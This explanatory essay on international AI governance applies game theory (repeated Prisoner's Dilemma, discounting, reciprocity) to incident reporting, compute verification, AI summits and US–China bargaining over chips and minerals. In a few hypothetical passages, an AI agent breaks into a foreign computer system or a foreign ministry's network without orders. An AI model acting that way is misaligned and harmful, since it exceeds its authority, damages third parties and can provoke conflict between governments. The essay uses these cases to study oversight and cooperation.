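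On 9 October 2026, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). It called this a national security duty and said that the administration would not tolerate late reports, but it did not specify any penalties. Eight days later, its head, Jay Clayton, said that it was still developing a reporting process and considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027.

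Other rules cover part of the gap. California's 2025 law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office rather than to the federal government. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given most network operators four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report that its agent had broken into someone else's network abroad.

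A company may also decide that obeying such a rule is not worth it. Suppose an incident costs it 10 in fines and bad publicity if it reports it, and 30 if it hides it and the government finds out. Hiding is cheaper if the chance of discovery is less than one in three. The government can increase the penalty for hiding incidents, get better at finding them, or be more lenient with companies that report them. American aviation regulators have used leniency since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can normally avoid a fine or suspension. Clayton has so far put more emphasis on developers' responsibility for whatever their products do.

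### The proposed incident registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing these models and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists want the registry to become public eventually.

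The OECD already collects AI incidents from news reports. A registry could add incidents that never reach the press, and it could inform governments that have no channel to Washington or Beijing. It would be more valuable if victims could file reports as well as companies, because comparing the two sets would help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, victims report 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The registry would contain 80 different incidents. Companies reported 30 of the 50 that victims reported, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total, so the registry missed about 20. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Companies are probably more willing to report an incident that a victim has already noticed, so the true number missing is probably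 higher.

A registry would also help governments interpret alarms. In the earlier example, only one alarm in seven was genuine because breaches occurred in 1% of months. If they occurred in 10% of months, 64% of alarms would be genuine. Governments can't tell how common breaches are unless somebody records them.

However, a registry of incidents would not show that a company had ignored a containment standard if no incident followed. This is partly why the scientists also want independent oversight. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Governments may not agree. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

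### What outsiders could verify

Large-scale AI development is easier to observe than most software development because it requires data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a data centre with 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the old American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would use more than 100 megawatts, so satellite images and electricity data would probably reveal it. A hidden site with 1,000 of these chips would need about eight years to reach that threshold, but it could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about three months.

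Outsiders can therefore estimate a country's large-scale computing capacity without much help from its government. They need access to find out what the chips are doing. Under one proposal, developers would declare each training run and save copies of the model as it develops. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they got the same result. If a developer had falsified 2% of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 100 of them would have an 87% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch.

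*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. These use security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, but that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the necessary technology. Governments would also want a way to prove a fact about a model to a rival without handing over the model.

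Inspectors can miss activities that have not been declared to them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material but failed to discover its secret weapons programme, part of which was at the same complex as that material. An AI developer could similarly give inspectors accurate records from one data centre while secretly training another model elsewhere. Hiding the training would be harder for the largest models, because the second data centre would also have to be enormous.

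Promises about how people use AI are harder to verify than promises about how much computing they use. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the presidents' understanding on military decisions. A military could use a software update to remove the requirement for an officer's approval, and no satellite would detect the change.

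### A hidden breach

Suppose both governments have promised that no company will use a frontier model before outsiders have tested it, but a company secretly uses an untested model in its own research. What other governments learn depends on whether anything goes wrong.

| Device | If nothing goes wrong | If the model breaks into a foreign computer system |
|---|---|---|
| **OECD reporting framework** | The company's report still describes its usual tests | The company may mention the incident in its next yearly update |
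| **US–China incident channel** | No alert | An alert, if the company informs its government and the incident meets the threshold |
| **Proposed registry** | No entry | An entry from the company, or from the victim if victims can file reports |
| **Verification of chips and data centres** | Inspectors may find an undeclared training run, but not the missing test | Records from the chips may help to identify the model responsible |

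The OECD framework and the incident channel would therefore reveal the breach only if the company or its government chose to disclose it. A registry could reveal it without their help, but only after somebody had suffered harm and reported it. Of the four, only verification could expose the breach before it caused harm, though inspectors would probably need a whistleblower or access to the company's test records to prove that it had skipped the test. The United States and China have not agreed to any such inspections.

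## How expected future dealings sustain cooperation

Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the cheater then loses something. Under anarchy, the cheater's partners have to impose that loss. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither side can punish the other later, so both defect. If two governments expect to keep dealing with each other, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, and that threat may be enough to keep both from cheating.

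### The condition for cooperation

Suppose A and B play the earlier game repeatedly, with no known end. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, so if δ is 0.9, getting 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now.

If A always keeps its promise, it gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ). If A breaks it, A gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

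R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With the payoffs used here, this threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

A δ above 0.5 makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If each government expects the other to defect in every round, defecting remains the best reply however patient they are.

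Each government also has to pass the test separately. If a lopsided agreement gives A 4 and B 2 in each round, A needs a δ of only 0.25 but B needs 0.75. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) likewise finds that unequal agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain when governments do not know which round will be the last. If both knew that it was round ten, both would defect in it, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Axelrod (2000) argues that because players do not know when the game will end, even egoists have an incentive to develop cooperation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thinks the last-round problem has limited importance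 in world politics, since governments rarely know which of their dealings will be the last.

### Breaches that take time to discover

The condition so far assumes that B discovers A's breach after one round. If B needs k rounds, A collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), or

δ ≥ ((T − R) / (T − P))^(1/k).

With the same payoffs, A needs a δ of 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four.

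Faster detection and greater patience both deter cheating by making future punishment count for more when a government decides whether to cheat. For a government with a δ of 0.84 that expects to cheat undetected for four rounds, a payoff in the first round of punishment counts for about half as much as a payoff today. The same is true for a government with a δ of 0.5 that expects to be caught after one round.

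Fearon's model treats time as continuous, so it gives an exact trade-off between a government's patience and the time its partner needs to detect and answer a breach. If r is the government's annual discount rate and Δ is that delay in years, the government keeps its promise with these payoffs when rΔ ≤ ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it would keep its promise even if the delay were almost seven years. At 100% a year, it would do so only if it expected a delay of no more than about eight months. Halving the delay makes up for doubling the discount rate, so inspectors can help offset a government's impatience by detecting breaches sooner.

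### A breakthrough that ends the game

An AI breakthrough could end the game. Let h be the chance of this in each round, and suppose for now that each government's payoffs afterwards do not depend on its earlier behavior. Those payoffs are then the same whether it cheated or cooperated, so they do not affect the choice between the two. A future round counts only if the game is still going on, so the discount factor δ becomes δ(1 − h).

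With δ = 0.95 and h = 0.3, the result is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. Cooperation therefore survives if a partner discovers a breach after one round, where the threshold is 0.5, but fails if discovery takes two rounds, where the threshold is 0.71. The government's patience has not changed, but it has less reason to fear punishment because the punishment may never arrive.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest δ(1 − h) that sustains cooperation | Highest h that a government with δ = 0.95 can tolerate |
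|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |

Oye points out that repeated play requires payoffs to stay fairly stable from round to round, which is a generous assumption. Changes in military budgets usually leave payoffs stable, but a surprise attack does not when attackers have the advantage, because it alters what both sides can do afterwards. A slightly better AI model resembles a budget increase, while one that gave its owner a lasting military advantage would be more like a surprise attack.

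Suppose a government that is cheating when the breakthrough comes gains a permanent lead worth G. Without that lead, cheating leaves it about 2 units worse off under one-round detection. The chance of the lead adds 0.95 × 0.3 × G to the value of cheating, so cooperation breaks down once G exceeds about 7, little more than the payoff from two rounds of mutual cooperation. Patience can even make cooperation harder. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley argues that the more a party values the future, the more reason it has to choose conflict now if it expects to lose bargaining strength.

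### How institutions lengthen the shadow

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane listed four things that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, stakes that recur regularly, reliable information about what others have done, and quick feedback when others change their conduct. Governments can use institutions to improve each of them.

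Regular meetings make it more likely that two governments will deal with each other again on the same issue. If δ is 0.95 but there is only a 60% chance of another meeting, the next round counts for 0.57 as much as the current one. A fixed schedule that increases the chance to 90% raises this weight to 0.86, which is enough to sustain cooperation even if discovery takes four rounds. A schedule may also outlast the people who agreed to it. Oye expects political leaders in their final term to discount the future more heavily than those who hope for re-election, but their officials may still have to attend next year's meeting.

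Governments can also divide a large bargain into small steps. In Oye's example, the parties to a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars are less tempted to cheat if they split it into a series of deliveries and payments. In the game, dividing one round into ten equal steps cuts the most a government can lose to cheating in a single step from 3 to 0.3. Two governments could begin by exchanging reports about criminals' misuse of AI and, if that went well, move on to reports about their own companies' accidents. But if both know which step is the last, they again have reason to cheat, so the series has to lead into further dealings. Some acts also cannot be divided, such as letting a rival copy a model's weights, which a government cannot undo if the rival then cheats.

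A third method is to link AI to something else that the governments do repeatedly, such as trade. Suppose B answers a breach by defecting on AI and also withdrawing a trade benefit worth L to A in each later round. A's payoff during the punishment falls from P to P − L, and the condition becomes (δ(1 − h))ᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P + L). In the earlier example where cooperation failed, with 0.665 and two rounds' delay, an L of just over 0.5 restores it. B could also keep withholding the trade benefit after an AI breakthrough had ended the game over AI, because trade continues. The US–China dialogue on AI is already linked to trade, since officials prepare it through the two countries' trade consultations. But B has to be willing to bear its own losses from reduced trade, and a quarrel about tariffs can then spread to AI.

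### The summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits look like a repeated game. Governments held four between November 2023 and February 2026, six to twelve months apart, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. Governments that signed a declaration could expect to meet most of the other signatories again.

Summit participants could not expect anyone to ask what they had done since the previous summit. At Seoul, though, they did receive an interim version of the expert report they had commissioned at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and governments promised to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks by then.

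The deadline had some effect on the companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit, but other companies missed the deadline. The Paris statement noted the earlier voluntary commitments without recording who had kept them, and it contained no thresholds. At New Delhi, companies made new promises to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but the declaration did not assess the old ones. Outside researchers, including the American organisation METR, have tracked the published frameworks, but they cannot make a government answer for a missing threshold.

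If nobody reviews a promise, k in the formula has no upper limit. As k grows, δᵏ shrinks towards zero, and no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. A government that broke its word after Seoul could attend the meetings in Paris and New Delhi with little fear that its partners would raise the matter, so the prospect of those meetings gave it little reason to comply.

Members of the World Trade Organization review each other's trade policies at fixed intervals, every three years for the largest traders, using one report from the government under review and another from the secretariat. The hosts of the Geneva AI summit could ask for something simpler, such as one page from each signatory on what it has done about its Seoul and New Delhi promises. Even this would be awkward because the summits' themes have changed from safety to action to impact, so a government can treat an old promise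 as belonging to a different conference.

### Fearon's objection

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, governments have already settled what counts as cooperation. Fearon argues that they must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and that this is harder when they expect to deal with each other far into the future. Each government has more reason to hold out for better terms if it expects to live with them for a long time.

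In his model, each state prefers a different agreement, as in the earlier choice between two definitions, but here both suffer until one gives in. If the better terms are worth 1 more each year than the worse terms, and the difference lasts forever, it is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10% and 20 at a rate of 5%. A more patient state, with the lower rate, therefore gains twice as much from getting the better terms, while it loses the same amount from another year without an agreement.

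Call the values of the two agreements to state 1 x and y, with x the larger, and to state 2 1 − x and 1 − y. If c₁ and c₂ are what the states lose each year without an agreement, the expected delay whenever they do not settle at once is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's numerical example, x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If r falls to 5%, the average delay rises to two years and the chance of agreeing in the first year falls to 39%. As r approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit, even though enforcement becomes easier.

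Trade negotiations offer some support. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. Later, in the Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected to be bound by the result.

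He also reinterprets the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to face each other for decades, which should have favoured arms control. But in June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but preferred to wait for better terms. An American official who believes that export controls will steadily widen the US lead over China could reason the same way about AI.

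This evidence is suggestive at best, since Fearon chose a few cases and could not measure the leaders' discount rates. A later paper, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), used a random sample of agreements from different fields and found that those with no fixed end took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. The difference is in the direction Fearon predicted, but governments may leave the end open mainly when the subject is important, which would slow the talks anyway.

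The finding also suggests a remedy, which is for governments to make short agreements that they expect to renew, so that nobody has to accept bad terms forever. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, regards a limited duration as insurance against events that nobody can foresee when signing. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, exporting countries accepted quotas for a limited period and redistributed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. A two-year agreement on testing AI models would similarly harm the losing side less than a permanent one. Both governments would still have to expect to renew it, or they would be tempted to cheat near the end.

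Fearon mentions other things that can shorten the delay. His model allows only two agreements, but real negotiators can often compromise between them. They may still stall if neither knows how badly the other needs a deal. In a large group, a government that holds out too long risks exclusion. France and Germany used this threat against Britain when they negotiated the Single European Act in the 1980s. It would work against a middle power in an AI agreement but would have little effect on the United States or China, because an agreement without either would lose much of its purpose. An established institution can also make failure embarrassing. Newspapers warned that the whole trade system would collapse if a GATT round failed, but few people would say the same of an AI summit.

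Fearon predicts that when governments expect that nobody can enforce an agreement, they will not bargain seriously and may sign something vague for other political purposes. Governments may therefore agree easily on summit declarations because they do not expect the texts to constrain them. If Britain's negotiations over the Manchester Compact become slow and bad-tempered, that could mean governments have begun to take the terms seriously.

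### Whether AI's speed shortens the horizon

People who expect AI to transform world politics within a few years have reason to doubt that the shadow of the future is long enough to sustain cooperation. If AI systems can soon do most of the work of improving AI, the first country to reach that point might increase its lead too fast for others to catch up. Both h and G would then be high, and neither government would give much weight to punishments due several rounds later.

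But no single advance has ended a comparable competition so far. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, and then spent four decades in an arms race with the Soviet Union, during which the two signed several arms control agreements. In AI, developers have often matched a rival's model within months, as DeepSeek did with V3. If h is 5% instead of 30%, a government with a δ of 0.95 gives the next round a weight of 0.90, and cooperation can survive six rounds of undetected cheating instead of one.

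The record favours the second view, but it covers only AI systems that still depended on people for much of their own development. The condition also depends on what governments believe, and the more alarmed government decides the outcome. If Washington puts h at 5% and Beijing puts it at 30%, Beijing will still find it worthwhile to commit a breach that takes two rounds to discover. If Washington knows this, it will not rely on the agreement.

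Rapid progress makes cooperation harder to sustain even if no advance is final. Suppose developers release a new generation of models every four months and governments review compliance once a year. A cheater can then go undetected for three generations, which raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.79. Reviewing compliance every four months would bring it back to 0.5. Annual reviews may therefore suit tariffs, which change slowly, but be much too infrequent for AI.

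Fearon's model predicts that states will agree more quickly when they have less time to enjoy the gains. Governments that expected a breakthrough soon would have little reason to spend years arguing over terms, but they would also have less reason to keep the agreement they reached. Governments that expect a long competition face the opposite problem. If the former official Chris McGuire is right that China believes it can catch up, Beijing expects many more dealings with its rivals, which makes a promise easier to enforce, but it also has a reason to delay a deal until it can negotiate as an equal.

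## Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The prospect of future dealings deters a government from cheating only if its partners respond to what it does. The usual response is reciprocity, which means returning good for good and bad for bad in roughly equal measure. *Reciprocity in International Relations* (Keohane, 1986) divides this idea into contingency, where each side's conduct depends on what the other has done, and equivalence, where each side gives about as much as it receives.

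In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equal value in a set order, and either can stop if the other does not deliver. In diffuse reciprocity, a member contributes to a group because it expects to benefit as long as the group works, and nobody checks whether each contribution brings an equal return. Keohane adapted the distinction from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic and social exchange. In economic exchange, the parties specify exactly what they owe and need not trust each other. In social exchange, people have only a general obligation to repay.

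### Tariff cuts for one partner or for all

Trade policy offers examples of both specific and diffuse reciprocity. Until 1923, the United States generally followed a conditional most-favoured-nation rule. If it cut its tariff on French wine in return for a French cut on American wheat, Italy could claim the lower wine tariff only by making an equivalent concession. Under the unconditional rule, which the United States adopted in 1923 and GATT later made general, Italy gets the lower tariff automatically.

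The conditional rule made concessions insecure. Suppose France makes concessions to the United States in return for a wine tariff of 20% while its rivals face 30%. If the United States then grants Italy a tariff of 10% in return for concessions, France loses its advantage and has to bargain again. A French government that expects this will offer less in the first place. The unconditional rule solves this problem but lets Italy benefit without conceding anything.

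GATT negotiators limited such free riding by bargaining over each product mainly with the countries that supplied most of it. If France sells 80% of the wine that Americans import, an American deal with France alone gives only about 20% of the benefit to countries that offered nothing in return. In 1979, governments also agreed on a subsidies code, and the United States gave some of the code's benefits only to countries that accepted its obligations. The abstract of Keohane's 1986 article in International Organization presents such trade institutions as ways to gain some benefits of both specific and diffuse reciprocity while guarding against their weaknesses.

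Insisting on equal concessions can also delay changes that would help a country even if others conceded nothing. Britain passed a Reciprocity of Duties Act in 1823 and spent much of the 1830s seeking tariff bargains, with little success. In the 1840s it cut its own tariffs without waiting for other countries. Keohane quotes a 1984 complaint by Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, that a country answering foreign barriers with its own only makes its own economy less efficient. But delay may make political sense if it persuades others to open their markets sooner. A government that would benefit from testing its own companies' AI models faces the same choice, since it forgoes that benefit for as long as it refuses to start before its rivals.

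### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat, the simplest strategy of specific reciprocity, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments organised by Robert Axelrod. Fourteen researchers submitted programs to the first, in 1979, to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). The payoffs were the same as in the earlier game, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

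Tit for tat was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. Axelrod published an analysis and invited people to try again. Tit for tat also won the second tournament, against 61 other entries and the random program. This time the players did not know how long each game would last.

Tit for tat's success depended partly on the other entries and the scoring. Rapoport and colleagues found that it would have come last if Axelrod had counted individual victories instead of total points, because it can never score more than its partner. When they rearranged the original scores into every possible two-stage tournament, tit for tat won only 11% of them, while another nice program won 30%.

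The results of the second tournament have held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran it 25,000 times with the surviving programs. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant that can recover from mutual defection won 31%. But when each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, the variant dropped to tenth and tit for tat ranked below it.

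### One mistaken defection

Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes, because each copies the other's. In the following game, A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in the second round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **B** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
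| **Payoffs (A, B)** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

B punishes A in round three. A, which has gone back to cooperating, treats this as a new offence and punishes B in round four. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each player's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead both to defect in every round. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the long-run average falls to that of two players who choose at random, as Grim (1996) notes in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*. With these payoffs, that is (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25.

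An AI agent could start such a feud by breaking into a foreign ministry's computers without orders from anyone. If the victim retaliated in kind, the agent's home government might know only that a foreign state had attacked it.

### How much to forgive

A government can end a feud by sometimes cooperating after a defection. It can't do this too often, or its partner will defect on purpose. A partner that defects once gains T − R = 2. If the government retaliates in the next round, the partner, now cooperating again, loses R − S = 3. Let q be the probability that the government forgives instead. Ignoring discounting, a single defection does not pay as long as

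3(1 − q) ≥ 2,

so q can be at most one-third. A partner that defects in every round gets an average of 1 + 4q, which exceeds the reward of 3 only if q is above one-half, so the limit of one-third applies. Impatience lowers it. For a partner with a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts for only 2.7, and the government can forgive at most about 26% of defections.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that forgiving one defection in three was also the most successful strategy in a simulation with frequent errors. Grim explains that players with higher scores became more common in each generation. Tit for tat first drove out the habitual defectors, then became less common as more forgiving strategies spread. In Grim's own version, where players met only their neighbours, the best strategy forgave two defections in three, so the right amount of forgiveness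 depends on who meets whom as well as on the payoffs.

If both governments forgive a third of defections and make no further mistakes, one mistake leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. But forgiveness also raises the average payoff of a partner that never cooperates from 1 to 2.33 per round and lowers the forgiving government's from 1 to 0.67.

Forgiveness by a fixed rule is easier to exploit than random forgiveness. A government that retaliates only after two defections in a row will never punish a rival that defects every other round. The rival then averages a payoff of 4 per round and the government 1.5. Random forgiveness avoids this, but Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that random decisions are unpopular in public policy. A foreign minister would struggle to justify to parliament leaving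 a breach unpunished because of a random draw.

Yi and colleagues propose instead that whoever makes a mistake should be responsible for repairing cooperation. A player normally follows tit for tat, departs from it after recognising its own error, and returns to it once both are cooperating or the other player has defected alone twice in a row. This avoids endless retaliation without allowing repeated exploitation. But a government has to know that it made a mistake, and it may not know if a company hasn't yet noticed what its own agent did.

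### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China have practised specific reciprocity over chips and the minerals used in electronics, although their bargain concerns trade, not AI safety. In December 2024, China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States. Observers widely saw this as retaliation for President Biden's latest restrictions on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

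The most closely matched exchange came a year later. On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain American blacklists. China responded on 9 October with broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Its measures included a similar rule on affiliates (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, each government suspended its measures for a year.

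The two governments therefore treated a one-year suspension of one American rule as equal to a one-year suspension of a package of Chinese rules. They judged this themselves, with no outside arbiter. Miller Canfield's *White House Suspends BIS Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the American suspension applied to listed firms from every country, so some foreign companies benefited without their governments giving anything in return, much as Italy did under the unconditional tariff rule.

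Both sides had suspended measures that were only weeks old. A weakness of specific reciprocity is that a government can create a new barrier to trade it away. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) interprets the suspensions as temporary steps that preserved each country's long-term leverage.

The US and Chinese governments have been more exact about timing than about value. In September 2026, they agreed to extend their truce to 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), and each then extended its own suspension to that date. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) criticises scholars for usually recognising only two patterns, one in which partners insist on both equal value and strict conditions, and one in which they insist on neither. The truce fits neither pattern, because its dates match to the day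 but nobody has shown that the concessions are worth the same.

The two sides then disagreed about what the bargain covered. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The department said it was preventing companies from evading existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry said the move contradicted what the governments had agreed.

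The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting minerals. The rental rule looks like a defection from that understanding. But American officials had already complained that China was shipping fewer rare-earth magnets, and more slowly, than they expected, so each government could believe the other had failed to keep its side first.

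China threatened "necessary measures", yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and related exports until 27 January. This may have been forgiveness, or China may have been saving its response for the January negotiations. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington policy institute, told VOA that China had suspended only restrictions aimed at the United States and kept its general licensing requirements. The next day, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

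### Matching effort in AI testing

The British and American governments made a more direct exchange over AI safety in April 2024, when they signed a memorandum between their institutes. They agreed to develop common tests, test at least one publicly available model together, and explore exchanging staff. The exchange had specific partners, but they had no formula for comparing the value of what each offered. Britain could offer engineers and had committed £100 million to its institute's predecessor, while the American institute had received about $10 million from Congress. But the leading AI companies were mostly American, so the United States could offer introductions to them.

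The institutes judged for themselves whether the exchange was fair. This arrangement was enough for the joint tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models later that year. But it protected Britain less when the White House temporarily blocked British access to new models in 2026, because Britain had little of comparable value to withhold.

OpenAI's promise of September 2026 involved more similar items. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside it, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. Anthropic had cooperated first, as a tit-for-tat player does.

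The two companies treated one's hosting of evaluators as equivalent to the other's, which is easier to judge than whether chips are equivalent to minerals. Even so, one company could let ten evaluators read its training records and publish their findings, while another showed two evaluators a finished model under a confidentiality agreement, and both would have embedded evaluators. Unless the evaluators can compare their terms in public, each company will largely decide for itself whether it has matched the other.

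### When specific reciprocity fails

Disagreement about value can turn even careful reciprocity into a feud. Suppose each government thinks an injury to itself is 20% worse than the other side thinks it is, and answers with what it considers an equal injury. The tenth reply will be about six times as large as the original offence (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If each government undervalues the other's concessions by 20% and returns only what it thinks it received, the tenth reply will be about a tenth as large as the original concession. Exchanging similar items reduces this risk, because a report on an AI accident is easier to compare with another such report than with a shipment of gallium.

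Specific reciprocity also fails when governments cannot detect breaches. Missing a breach has the same effect as forgiving it. A government that detects only half of its partner's breaches and punishes all of those imposes an expected loss of 1.5 for each breach, less than the 2 that the partner gains. With these payoffs, it has to detect at least two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, it cannot forgive any breach it detects, even one that may be a mistake. Promises about how a military uses AI would be especially hard to enforce this way.

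### Unequal contributions to the International Network

Members of the International Network contribute to common work without exchanging things of equal value. When governments founded it in November 2024, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on AI-generated content, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Most of this money was for the countries' own research programmes, not a shared budget. Kenya, another member, had not yet set up its own institute.

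Leadership has also been uneven. The United States was the first chair, and Britain helped to lead both testing exercises in 2025 and later became the coordinator. Smaller contributors can still supply something the others lack. For example, the February exercise included Swahili, which Kenyan officials have more reason to care about than most of their partners do.

The members' reports show who took part but not what each member spent or gained. This is enough to establish that contributions differ, but not that anyone is exploiting the group. Non-members can also benefit, because the Network publishes much of its advice on testing. A Chinese institute, for example, can use the published methods without joining or paying.

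A simple example shows the incentive to free-ride. Suppose each of the ten members can build a test that costs it 3 units and is worth 1 unit to every member, including the builder. If all ten build one, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. If one member builds nothing while the other nine continue, it gains 9 and they gain 6 each. If the nine stop building to punish it, everyone gets 0, so they would do better to tolerate the free rider. Contributors are better off than if nobody built any tests, as long as at least four members keep building them.

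Axelrod and Keohane called this difficulty the sanctioning problem. In a large group, members may be unable or unwilling to punish one offender without hurting themselves or others. The problem is less serious if a few members gain enough from their own work to do it alone. If Britain values its own test at 4 because it needs one domestically, it will build the test at a cost of 3 whatever the others do. The others benefit, but in Keohane's earlier terms this is closer to harmony than cooperation.

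The members could also reserve some benefits for those that contribute, as the United States did with the subsidies code. Test questions about biological weapons have to stay secret anyway, so contributors could share them only with one another. This would discourage free riding but leave poorer members with weaker tests, and a dangerous model released in one country can harm others.

### Moving from specific to diffuse reciprocity

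Keohane considers specific reciprocity suitable when governments feel little obligation to one another but could gain by cooperating. This suggests that they should start with small exchanges of equal value and insist less on strict equality as they gain confidence. Blau described personal relationships developing in a similar way, from minor favours that need little trust to larger ones.

One obstacle is that governments that return every favour immediately owe each other nothing. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, whom Keohane also draws on, argued that outstanding obligations help to hold a relationship together, because people hesitate to break with someone they still owe. Without such obligations, governments can leave more easily. To move towards diffuse reciprocity, one of them has to accept a small imbalance, for example by sharing a warning about a criminal group's AI tools without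 asking for one in return.

Trade provides some evidence that states can move from specific to diffuse reciprocity. The United States went from conditional bargains to a general rule in 1923, and GATT members later built on that rule. But this took decades, and the United States was rich and powerful enough after 1945 to accept unequal concessions from its allies. The change was also reversible, and by the early 1980s members of Congress were again proposing to make access to the American market depend on the access each trading partner allowed in return.

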